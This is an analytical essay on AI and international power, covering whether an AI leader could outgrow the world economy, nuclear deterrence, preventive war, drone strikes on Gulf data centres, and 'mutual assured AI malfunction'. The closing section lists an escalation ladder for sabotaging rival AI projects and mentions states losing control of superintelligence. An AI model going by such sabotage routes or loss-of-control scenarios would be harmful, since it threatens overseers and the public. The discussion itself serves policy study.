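| Years | Larger economy (growth rate) | Smaller economy (growth rate) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
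| 0 | 25 (2.5%) | 20 (2%) | 1.25 |
| 30 | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) | 2 |
| 39 | 1,000 (100%) | about 91 (9%) | 11 |

The smaller economy in this example is always ten years behind. It reaches 25 in year 10, and it would reach 1,000 in year 49. The delay stays the same, but ten years of growth makes a far larger difference in year 39 than at the start. Davidson gives a similar case in which the leader is 50 per cent larger, a lead of about 14 years at today's growth of 3 per cent. If output eventually doubled every two years, those 14 years would be seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times as large.

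The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 40, so it has to fail before then. Davidson thinks output could double within weeks at the limits of technology, more than fast enough for his argument. But the growth rate could stop rising much earlier if, as Trammell suggests, extra AI researchers run out of work they can usefully divide. If automation raised growth from 3 to 18 per cent and no further, a country that automated five years late would fall behind by a factor of almost two, and that ratio would then stay constant.

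### Why the leader would need half the world's output

The equation treats each country as isolated, but countries that trade can use each other's machines and inventions, so Davidson treats a trading bloc as a single economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. Davidson doubts that the United States could raise its share from a quarter to a half by bargaining, since its only threat would be to stop trading, which would shrink its own share.

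A country that leads in AI might outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. Eight times America's current 25 per cent would be an impossible 200 per cent, so he applies the gain to the ratio between American output and everyone else's. That ratio is now 1 to 3. Multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, which would put the American share at just over 70 per cent. The same calculation would raise China's share from about 20 per cent to two-thirds.

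Britain's history illustrates an eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world, but it is weak evidence that another will happen. Britain's gain took four centuries, most of them before steam power was common, and other countries still produced 92 per cent of world output at the end. For the United States to make the same relative gain, other countries' combined share would have to fall from 75 to about 27 per cent.

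A bloc could start much closer to the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States has about 25 per cent of world output, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5, for a total of 50.5 per cent. South Korea and Taiwan would add a little. But the bloc would lose its majority without the European Union, and these shares are measured at market exchange rates. Adjusted for differences in prices, the bloc's share is well below half.

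No country makes everything it needs, as the supply chain for chips shows. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would cause large economic losses, and considers a case in which every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could then outgrow the others. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that preserved its lead. If output were doubling every year, he argues, a government might think a short setback worthwhile.

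The argument depends on the break reducing both sides' output by the same proportion. If the leader has 60 per cent of world output, and the break cuts its output by two-thirds but everyone else's by only half, the two sides end up level. An American-led bloc that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would probably lose less than the United States alone, because it would keep the machines, factories and memory that American chips need.

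### How quickly others could copy the leader

Davidson finds one objection to his argument fairly convincing. The leading country has to discover each new technology, while other countries can copy it at much lower cost. Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. Copying is easy in AI too. Davidson thinks that just by announcing o1, a model that gives better answers when it reasons for longer, OpenAI made such systems much easier for others to build. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a model it rents, or buy a robot and take it apart.

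American companies would have good commercial reasons to spread their technology. AI labour is most useful when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use existing German factories to build better robots. A single American supplier could charge enough to keep most of the gain, but if several competed, the German firms might keep it. Either way, the new robots would be in Germany, and the factories that made the next generation would probably be there too.

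When an American company sells technology to a German one, both companies get richer, but Germany also learns how to make the technology, which reduces America's future share of world output. The seller has no reason to care about that. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would therefore have to ban its companies from making profitable sales and accept a lower national income in the meantime. Davidson thinks many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies to do this. He thinks an attempt would be more likely if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies wanted to leave authoritarian states behind. Export controls on chips are already a step in that direction, and a bloc led by China could do the same if China led in AI.

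He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He is unsure whether copying would keep an American-led bloc below 90 per cent of world output.

In the online discussion of the essay, one critic argued that Davidson overstates the importance of copying. If AI speeds up the leader's progress a hundredfold, the critic said, people elsewhere will still need months to take a new product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it will be obsolete. Spies would also learn less, because AI systems would do the secret work instead of people. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that copying an existing product should speed up at least as much as inventing one. The critic was considering a case where only one country had such AI for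 months or years. Davidson conceded that a six-month lead might be too large to overcome while AI software was improving explosively. He expected the other countries to get equally good AI once that rapid improvement ended, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come.

The answer to this dispute depends on how long the lead lasts compared with how long output takes to double. The best Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind the best American ones. Suppose two otherwise equal economies follow the same path, one of them 6.5 months later.

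| Time for output to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 1% |
| 1 year | 46% |
| 1 month | 90-fold |

Davidson estimates that, immediately after AGI, the stock of machines would take about a year to double. At that rate, a lead of 6.5 months would be valuable but nowhere near decisive. Such a lead would be decisive if machines doubled every month, but Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes at least six months to build even in China, so construction would first have to become many times faster.

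### Breakaway groups and energy from space

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If people foresee this, they may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that members might take the risk anyway, or find a way to bind themselves not to split again. He is more persuaded by two other answers. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop part of it from breaking away. The second answer is convincing for the United States or China, but weaker for a bloc of sovereign states, which has no common government.

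Even a large economic lead might be temporary, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If each country claimed a share of the rest in proportion to its output, a country that then had 90 per cent of world output would keep 90 per cent for good. It might get more if the first to arrive could take everything. He does not try to settle whether that is likely, and this part of the argument depends on technology much further off than factory robots.

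### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's chips. It would control almost all cognitive labour, since AI would by then do far more thinking than people. It would also need to acquire more than half the world's physical capital (factories, machines and buildings) before a competitor caught up.

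Davidson estimates that the rest of the world's physical capital is worth around $400 trillion, which is too much for the company to buy. If it acquired $1 trillion worth and had nine months before it lost its monopoly, doubling every month would bring its capital to $512 trillion. Doubling once a year, as Davidson expects immediately after AGI, would bring it to only about $1.7 trillion. For that reason, he originally thought this scenario unlikely. In a later note he finds it more plausible, because the company's AI might already be far beyond AGI when the nine months began.

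A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help a rival. But it would need to operate in countries whose governments could tax it, regulate it or take it over. Those governments would have a strong reason to do so once its factories looked useful for war. In the discussion of the essay, Davidson added that existing companies could hold out for a large share of the gains. ASML, for example, could wait six months and work with the second-best AI developer instead. The critic replied that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML or lure away its staff and suppliers.

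### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws on industrial history to argue that long-run growth comes from spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries (see Wellisz's 2024 review, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Many scholars have instead argued that a country rises by dominating the newest industries before its rivals and collecting the profits. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he points out that nearly every part of an economy could use a technology like electricity, so a country that adopts it widely gains far more than one that excels in a few industries.

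Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. Britain rose in the first, the United States and Germany overtook Britain in the second, and Japan challenged the United States in the third, which brought computers. German firms led the world in chemicals during the second, but the United States did more to spread machine-based manufacturing through its economy and became the larger power. Japan later excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms used computers across more of their economy. Ding told Wang, in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the countries which led in technology did not necessarily monopolise the latest inventions. He gives much of the credit to schools and training that taught large numbers of people the relevant engineering skills.

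Ding and Davidson both write about diffusion, but Ding mainly means the spread of a technology within a country, while Davidson means its spread to other countries. A country could sell its AI to everyone and still pull ahead because its own firms used it better. If Ding is right, a government that concentrates on keeping technology from its rivals may neglect the more important task of getting its own hospitals, builders and small firms to use it.

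Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies, which on his theory is another advantage that chip counts do not measure. ChinaTalk describes a 2023 paper in which he found China much weaker at this than its reputation for innovation suggests. Those judgements may not hold for AI, especially in manufacturing, where China builds factories and robots quickly.

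Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and in each of them people had to learn the new technology before it spread. AI agents could help firms adopt AI by rewriting their software or training their staff, so a shortage of engineers might delay AI less than it delayed electricity. But software developers who wrote 17 times as much code with AI released only 30 per cent more software, which suggests that organisations still limit the gains even where AI is easiest to adopt.

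### Why most growth forecasts are much lower

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth enough for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The Council of Economic Advisers lists several estimates of how much AI will add to GDP. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects 0.9 to 1.6 per cent for the United States over ten years, and the bank Goldman Sachs expects 7 per cent for the world over the same period. The highest ten-year estimate, by Aldasoro and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements, is 20 to 45 per cent. For comparison, one study put the gain from earlier information technology at about 14 per cent of American GDP.

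None of these gains would let the United States outgrow the rest of the world. If AI raised American output by 45 per cent and no other country gained anything, the American share of world output would rise from 25 to about 33 per cent.

The list also includes a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson of at least 45 per cent, but his figure is for annual growth, which would double an economy in less than two years. Hanson assumed that machines could do every human task, while the other forecasters assumed that they could only partly replace people. The low forecasts therefore do not refute Davidson, who starts from AI and robots that can do all the work. The forecasters who made them disagree with him mainly about whether, or how soon, that will happen.

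AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025. The Council of Economic Advisers argues that this rules out the lowest estimates, but that conclusion does not follow. Acemoglu's estimate concerns what firms gain by using AI, while the 1.3 per cent comes from spending on data centres and equipment, which can be built before anyone knows how much firms will gain from them.

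### What catch-up growth depends on

The Industrial Revolution made a few countries much richer than the rest, and historians call this the Great Divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers describes the last 25 years as a great convergence, in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones.

Poor countries do not catch up automatically. Estimates based on the Maddison Project, a database of historical incomes, put income per head in Britain at perhaps five times that in Mali in 1800 and about 25 times now. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries and found that new inventions now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. The internet reached poor countries only about six years after it reached rich ones. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use a technology after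 it arrives has widened. The availability of chatbots in Mali is therefore weak evidence that Malian firms will soon use AI as American ones do.

Differences in wages may widen this gap. A robot that costs $20,000 a year to own and run saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $40,000, but loses money if the worker earns $3,000. Rich countries therefore have more reason to automate, and investors have more reason to put their money there. Alonso and colleagues estimate that AI could raise American GDP by 4.7 to 19.5 per cent in the long run. The gain is largest, and poor countries fall furthest behind, if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers.

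Cheap robots could also prevent poor countries from growing richer the way Japan, South Korea and China did. Those countries sold goods made by low-paid workers, and used the income to buy machines and learn more difficult kinds of manufacturing. If robots in rich countries made such goods more cheaply, a poor country would have less to sell. China is much better placed than Mali to copy the leader, since it already has the necessary factories, engineers and savings. Copying could therefore stop the leader from outgrowing its main rivals while doing little for the poorest countries.

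### Whether a divergence is visible yet

A divergence is clear in who pays for AI and owns it, but much less clear in who uses it.

| Measure | American share of world total |
|---|---|
| Venture funding for generative AI start-ups | about 75% |
| AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% |
| AI systems at least as large as GPT-3 (2024) | 47% |
| World output | about 25% |
| ChatGPT traffic (November 2025) | 19% |

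These figures come from the Council of Economic Advisers or are calculated from its counts, except for the shares of compute and world output. ChatGPT is only one product, and OpenAI does not offer it in China, so the American share of all AI use is probably lower than 19 per cent. Visits are also a poor measure of economic benefit, because a visit from a pupil who wants help with homework counts as much as one from a company redesigning a factory.

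Private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $9 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of about twelve to one. China makes up for part of this gap with public money, an estimated $56 billion in 2025. Including that money would cut the ratio to less than two to one, though the public and private figures cover different years. The private figures also exclude what Amazon, Google and other large companies spend on their own data centres, where the American lead is much larger. Europe is further behind. Between 2013 and 2024, private investment in AI came to more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the European Union.

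Revenue is similarly concentrated. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that revenue at the top AI companies was tripling each year.

AI use is spread more widely, but not evenly. Israel and Singapore use Claude more per head than any other country. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, more than their share of output, while low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent. The ability to build models has also spread among richer countries. Microsoft found that seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the United States by only 11 months.

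Even American firms had not adopted AI very deeply by late 2025. The Council cites one survey in which 78 per cent of organisations used AI in 2024, and a business index in which 45 per cent of companies paid for it. But when the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, only about 10 per cent said yes in September 2025, up from less than 4 per cent two years earlier. The Census question is the best guide to economic effects, because other surveys can count a firm as a user if a few employees use a chatbot.

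The Council of Economic Advisers finds a hint of divergence in growth rates. Members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5 per cent between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1 per cent for the G7 group of rich democracies. This is poor evidence about AI's effect on growth, because the partnership was formed only in December 2025, after the period measured. Its members also range from Japan to Qatar, and some countries belong to both groups.

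AI is still a small part of the American economy. Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that spending on AI computing power is about $250 billion a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026). Fortune (2025) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from official figures. The full $160 billion is only about half a per cent of one year's American output.

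If growth had become superexponential, the leader's growth rate would be rising every year, and so would its lead over the growth rates of smaller economies. In the latest quarter the American economy grew at an annual rate of 1.5 per cent, or about 1.8 per cent with Epoch AI's correction for Nvidia. Both rates are below the 2.3 per cent a year an economy needs to double in 30 years. China's growth has slowed, but it is still faster than that of the United States.

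## Military strength, deterrence and data centres as targets

A country that can defeat or intimidate its rivals does not have to outgrow them. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI to Marines facing swordsmen, but he only lists the military jobs AI could do and gives no evidence of how that work would become usable force. Much of it would depend on steps that thinking alone cannot speed up, such as firing a prototype missile or training a crew. If a country looked likely to succeed, its rivals would have a reason to attack its data centres before it did.

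### Five ways to turn AI labour into force

AI agents could design new weapons quickly, but engineers would still have to build prototypes, test them and find out why they failed. Making the materials can also account for most of the cost. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). More than four-fifths of the money went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Extra physicists would have saved little at Los Alamos, but they might have perfected the gas centrifuge, which later enriched uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that the wartime methods needed. AI could likewise help a weapons programme most by finding a method that needs fewer or smaller plants and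 less testing, but nobody can count on that. There seems to be no public measurement of how much AI speeds up weapons research.

Cyber operations have the fewest physical steps, because AI agents can write an attack, test it on copies of the target's software and launch it from a data centre. AI's cyber abilities are also the best measured, because government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test them. The American lead may be wider in cyber than in most other abilities, since American and British officials found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks. Amodei writes that models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure, though his company sells that model. The slowest step in a real operation is getting into a particular enemy's networks and staying there until the attack is needed,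 since a routine software update can cut off access. Defenders can also use agents to find and repair the faults that attacks exploit, so an advantage may last only until the other side has patched its systems.

In intelligence work, agents can read far more intercepted messages and satellite images than human analysts can. Somebody still has to collect the material and confirm the agents' findings, and those steps are slower. The American military has acknowledged using AI tools to help choose targets in its 2026 war with Iran, with people making the final decisions. Congressman Pat Harrigan said AI data processing had made it possible to strike more than 2,000 targets. This is good evidence that armies can use AI analysis on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct, or how many of them human analysts would have found without AI.

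Armies have wanted AI to help with planning for decades. ScienceBlog quotes Edward Geist of RAND on an American experiment in the 1980s that tried to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans. AI agents could now compare thousands of plans overnight, but commanders still have to choose one, and their units need months or years of training to be able to carry it out. Faster planning can also lead to mistakes sooner. Government Executive (2018) reports that RAND researchers worried commanders might order strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information.

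Factory work is the slowest step in production, because AI agents can improve a drone's design but cannot build the drone. Iran has very little AI capacity, but it launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the United Arab Emirates in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. A state with a large AI workforce and few factories might struggle to match that.

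The military value of a lead in AI depends on how a state uses it. The United States' 6.5-month lead over China in AI models might be long enough to break into an important network or search years of intercepted communications. It is much too short to design, test and mass-produce a new missile, unless AI also speeds up development and production.

### Whether a lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

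Even if a state had a very successful cyber or drone programme, a nuclear-armed rival could still destroy its cities. Nuclear deterrence relies on this threat, and so on second-strike capability, which means having enough weapons that would survive a surprise attack to retaliate with. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani call this capability the central pillar of deterrence and point out that states have struggled to impose their full political preferences on nuclear-armed rivals.

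The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union still took control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly did not make other states obey, because the American government was unwilling to use nuclear weapons for most of its aims. A monopoly on superintelligence might be more useful, since it would offer many options short of mass killing.

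To remove a rival's second strike, an attacker would have to find almost all of its nuclear weapons, destroy them before anyone could launch them, and shoot down any that remained. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, suggest that AI might help by detecting submarines, which would make the ocean "transparent", by locating the trucks that carry missiles on land, or by making a working missile shield possible. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks that a large AI lead could allow one nuclear power to disarm another, which none has been able to do for decades.

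The required reliability is extremely high. Suppose an attacker destroys each submarine or missile launcher with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that none of 10 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

One surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. An attacker that had a 99 per cent chance of hitting each of 100 targets would still face retaliation almost two times in three. A missile shield would help less than it seems to. If it stopped each of ten incoming warheads 90 per cent of the time, at least one would get through in about 65 per cent of cases.

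The assumption of independence favours the defender. If a single breakthrough in sensing revealed every submarine, the attacker's chance of destroying them all could be close to its chance of destroying one, because it would tend to succeed or fail against all of them together. But it could not rehearse the attack, so its leaders would be risking their country on a method that nobody had tried in war. They would also need ships to place sensors in the ocean before AI could analyse the sounds, and a rival would have years to notice.

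RAND held workshops on AI and nuclear war in 2017. According to Government Executive, its report concluded that AI could rapidly improve one country's ability to target another's nuclear weapons, and that the second country might then build more weapons or even consider striking first. The second country could also add decoys, move its launchers more often, or prepare to fire as soon as its radar showed an attack. Building more launchers is fairly safe but costs more than preparing to fire on warning, which could let a faulty radar cause a nuclear war. RAND's researchers also thought better monitoring could make each side less likely to misread the other.

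Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", in which the leading state can neutralise its rival's nuclear weapons, from "subnuclear dominance", in which the rival's nuclear weapons still work but the leader can win any conflict short of nuclear war. Their examples of capabilities that could give subnuclear dominance include advanced drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Subnuclear dominance looks much easier to achieve. It would help the leader a lot in a dispute over a strait or a small ally, where a nuclear threat is hard to believe, but much less if the leader threatened the rival's survival.

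### Why a coming shift in power can cause war now

A state that expects to be much weaker next year may prefer to fight this year, even if nothing else would make war worthwhile. Political scientists call this preventive war, and bargaining may fail to avoid it.

Suppose two states contest something worth 1 a year, such as the income from a sea route, and each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the declining state fought today, it would have a 0.5 chance of winning the whole stream, but by next year the chance will be only 0.2 because its rival's AI workforce will have grown. War would cost the declining state c.

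Value of fighting now = 0.5 × 10 − c = 5 − c

Value of waiting = at most 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10) = 2.8

The rival can offer at most 1 this year, because that is all there is. From next year, the rival has no reason to concede more than the declining state could expect to win by fighting, which is 2, or 1.8 in today's terms. Fighting now is therefore better for the declining state whenever war costs less than 2.2.

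Both sides could do better with a deal, since war would hurt the rival too. The rival might sincerely promise to keep sharing the income equally, but nothing would force it to do so once it was stronger, and the declining state knows this. An outside guarantor could solve the problem, but great powers rarely have one.

Nuclear weapons change the answer by raising c, the cost of war. If a conventional war costs 1, fighting is worth 4 and the declining state attacks. If a nuclear war costs 100, ten times as much as everything in dispute, fighting is worth −95 and even a very bad peace is better. A conventional war that might turn nuclear is a harder case. Suppose it costs 1, with a probability p that it escalates and costs another 100. The expected cost is 1 + 100p, which exceeds 2.2 once p exceeds 1.2 per cent.

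The 2.8 is an upper limit, because a later war would also cost the declining state something, so the rival could offer it less without provoking a war. If the rival conceded nothing at all after this year, waiting would be worth only 1. The declining state would then fight unless war cost more than 4, and it would accept a nuclear risk of up to 3 per cent.

The result depends even more on what leaders expect to happen if they wait. If they believed that falling behind in AI meant conquest, and valued that outcome at −50, they would attack even with a 54 per cent chance of nuclear war. The speed of the shift in power also matters. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 0.5 to 0.45 in a year, waiting could be worth 5.05, so the state might have no reason to attack even if fighting caused no losses. The decades-long adoption of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would be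 much safer in this respect than a sudden leap.

RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* sets out the variables that push states towards preventive military action and applies them to AGI, to assess whether states might fight to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI sums up the answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that this creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because keeping leaders ignorant seems irresponsible, but convincing them that AGI will decide the fate of nations could make an attack more likely, whether or not the prediction is true.

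Historical precedent is somewhat reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States did neither. Governments have been more willing to attack the nuclear programmes of countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and the United States and Israel did in Iran in 2025. China and the United States both have large nuclear arsenals, so the cases of restraint are closer to their situation.

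### The data centre as a target

An AI workforce is unusually vulnerable in war because so much of it can be in one place. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of about 1.2 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei's Horinger site. That equals about 6 per cent of the AI computing capacity that companies worldwide had bought by the end of 2025, but a smaller share of today's total.

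The owner of a large data centre cannot hide it. Satellite images show its substation and rows of cooling equipment, as they did at Horinger, and military planners have better images than researchers do. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, makes the same point about cloud computing in general, noting that every data centre has an address even though people talk about the cloud as if it were nowhere.

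The attacker also has the advantage on price. The Hindustan Times article puts the cost of AI capacity at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, including servers. A simple long-range attack drone costs perhaps $50,000, so a thousand of them would cost about $50 million, or 0.1% of the cost of a one-gigawatt site. Many would miss or be shot down, and one drone cannot destroy a whole campus, but an attacker may only need to cut off the power or cooling that the chips need to run. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads cyber security for the Emirati government, says in Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) that protection has to extend to substations, cable routes and undersea links.

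Destroying a great power's whole AI workforce would still be difficult. American capacity is spread over many sites, and the United States would answer an attack on its territory with force. Data centres that American companies build abroad are more exposed, because the host countries have no nuclear weapons and may be much closer to an enemy.

### What the Iran war did to the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain with a nearby explosion. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. Amazon divides each region into zones so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S.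 Ambitions for AI* describes disruption to banking, payments and consumer services across an area with 50 million people.

The World Economic Forum (2026) called this the first time that anyone had targeted data centres in war. The Middle East Institute disagrees, saying that Russia and Ukraine both treated them as strategic targets from the first day of their war. The Iranian news agency Mehr argues that a data centre serving both military and economic purposes loses the immunity of a civilian site. Iran's justification could apply in many countries and would cover a large part of the industry, because armies increasingly rent ordinary cloud services.

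Fires, power cuts and water from firefighting after the strikes damaged the equipment. More than six months later, over 130 services at the Abu Dhabi site and 140 at the Bahrain site were still disrupted, and Amazon had restored only five at each, according to the Hindustan Times article. A second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April. By October, Amazon had given up trying to recover data that customers in Bahrain had not moved before the region went offline, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

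Rules meant to protect national data made matters worse because they generally require companies in the Gulf to keep sensitive data inside the country, where drones were striking. The UAE had to let some organisations move their data abroad. In Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs suggests that Gulf states should keep copies of their data outside the region while retaining legal control over them.

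Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) notes that none of the sites Iran hit was an AI data centre. The attacks are therefore good evidence that cheap drones can put a large cloud site out of action for months, but only indirect evidence about AI capacity. Iran has also threatened AI sites. In April its armed forces published a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project for OpenAI under construction near an air base used by American troops.

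That threat has changed Emirati plans. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a campus that was meant to reach 5 gigawatts on a single site of 26 square kilometres. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the rest of the campus will probably become a network of data centres across the country, with interceptors and jamming equipment. Officials are also considering building some of it underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. This account comes from anonymous sources, and G42, the Emirati company in charge, says only that work is going ahead as planned.

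EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite the damage, delays and a sharp rise in insurance costs. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, though only $2 billion of that was new. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were almost finished in October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, but OpenAI, the intended tenant, had reportedly not signed a lease as of September.

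Continued building is weak evidence that companies will commit to new projects, because a company that abandons a half-built data centre loses most of the money it has put in. Tahir Gok, a consultant on the region's data centres, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further investment. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off."

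The effect on the world's AI capacity is small so far. In an April analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, and thought companies could build many of the lost ones elsewhere. He was more concerned about Gulf investment. Investors there reportedly put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, money earned largely from oil that has to pass through the strait, but this is a small part of what the world spends on AI.

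### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Iran attacked data centres to punish countries that host American forces and companies. Hendrycks and colleagues think that great powers could threaten each other's data centres to stop anyone from using AI to dominate the rest. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side could attack without being destroyed itself.

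One argument for deterrence starts with a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Either way, the first state has a strong reason to stop the project, which is easier to stop than to protect. Knowing this, the rival should not try for dominance.

The threats form a ladder:

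1. Spies read the developer's messages and find out how the project works.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage it, for example by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling system or a nearby power station.
4. Missiles or drones hit the data centre or its power supply.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

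Secret sabotage may be hard to recognise, because large training runs often go wrong by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival would have years to sabotage the construction, and hackers could still get in afterwards.

"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers. That seems too strong, because deterrence requires each side to know what the other will attack and when, and neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have announced such a policy. Stuxnet, the sabotage the paper cites, also only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The computer code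 damaged uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran rebuilt and expanded the programme. Its enemies later escalated to air strikes, which they could risk because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

Detection is a serious difficulty. Satellites can show that a data centre is running, but the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and automate AI research the next. Satellites also cannot detect a better algorithm, which gives off no heat. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a previously unknown flaw in a phone or in Slack, an office messaging service, is enough to spy on most AI companies. They also propose inspections by AI systems, which would examine a site's code and report only whether the site was building something forbidden. They admit that these inspections are speculative. Spying may also become harder if companies use AI agents to guard their networks.

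States would also have to agree on a red line. A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI models improve a little at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, in which a population of AI systems designs its successors. Companies already use AI for part of this work, and no particular day will mark the change from helping to taking over. A rival could strike so early that it attacks an ordinary business, or wait so long that the project has already succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that automated research might be ten times faster, in which case a project would make ten months' worth of ordinary progress in the month a rival spent confirming a report. They propose that states agree on the steps of escalation in advance and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. This could work between governments that talk regularly,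 but they could still honestly disagree about whether a gradual change had crossed the line.

Critics worry most about escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would be dangerously unstable because it would rest only on the threat of missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. They want states to develop better cyberattacks to avoid needing missiles, and to build data centres far from cities in case missile strikes happen anyway.

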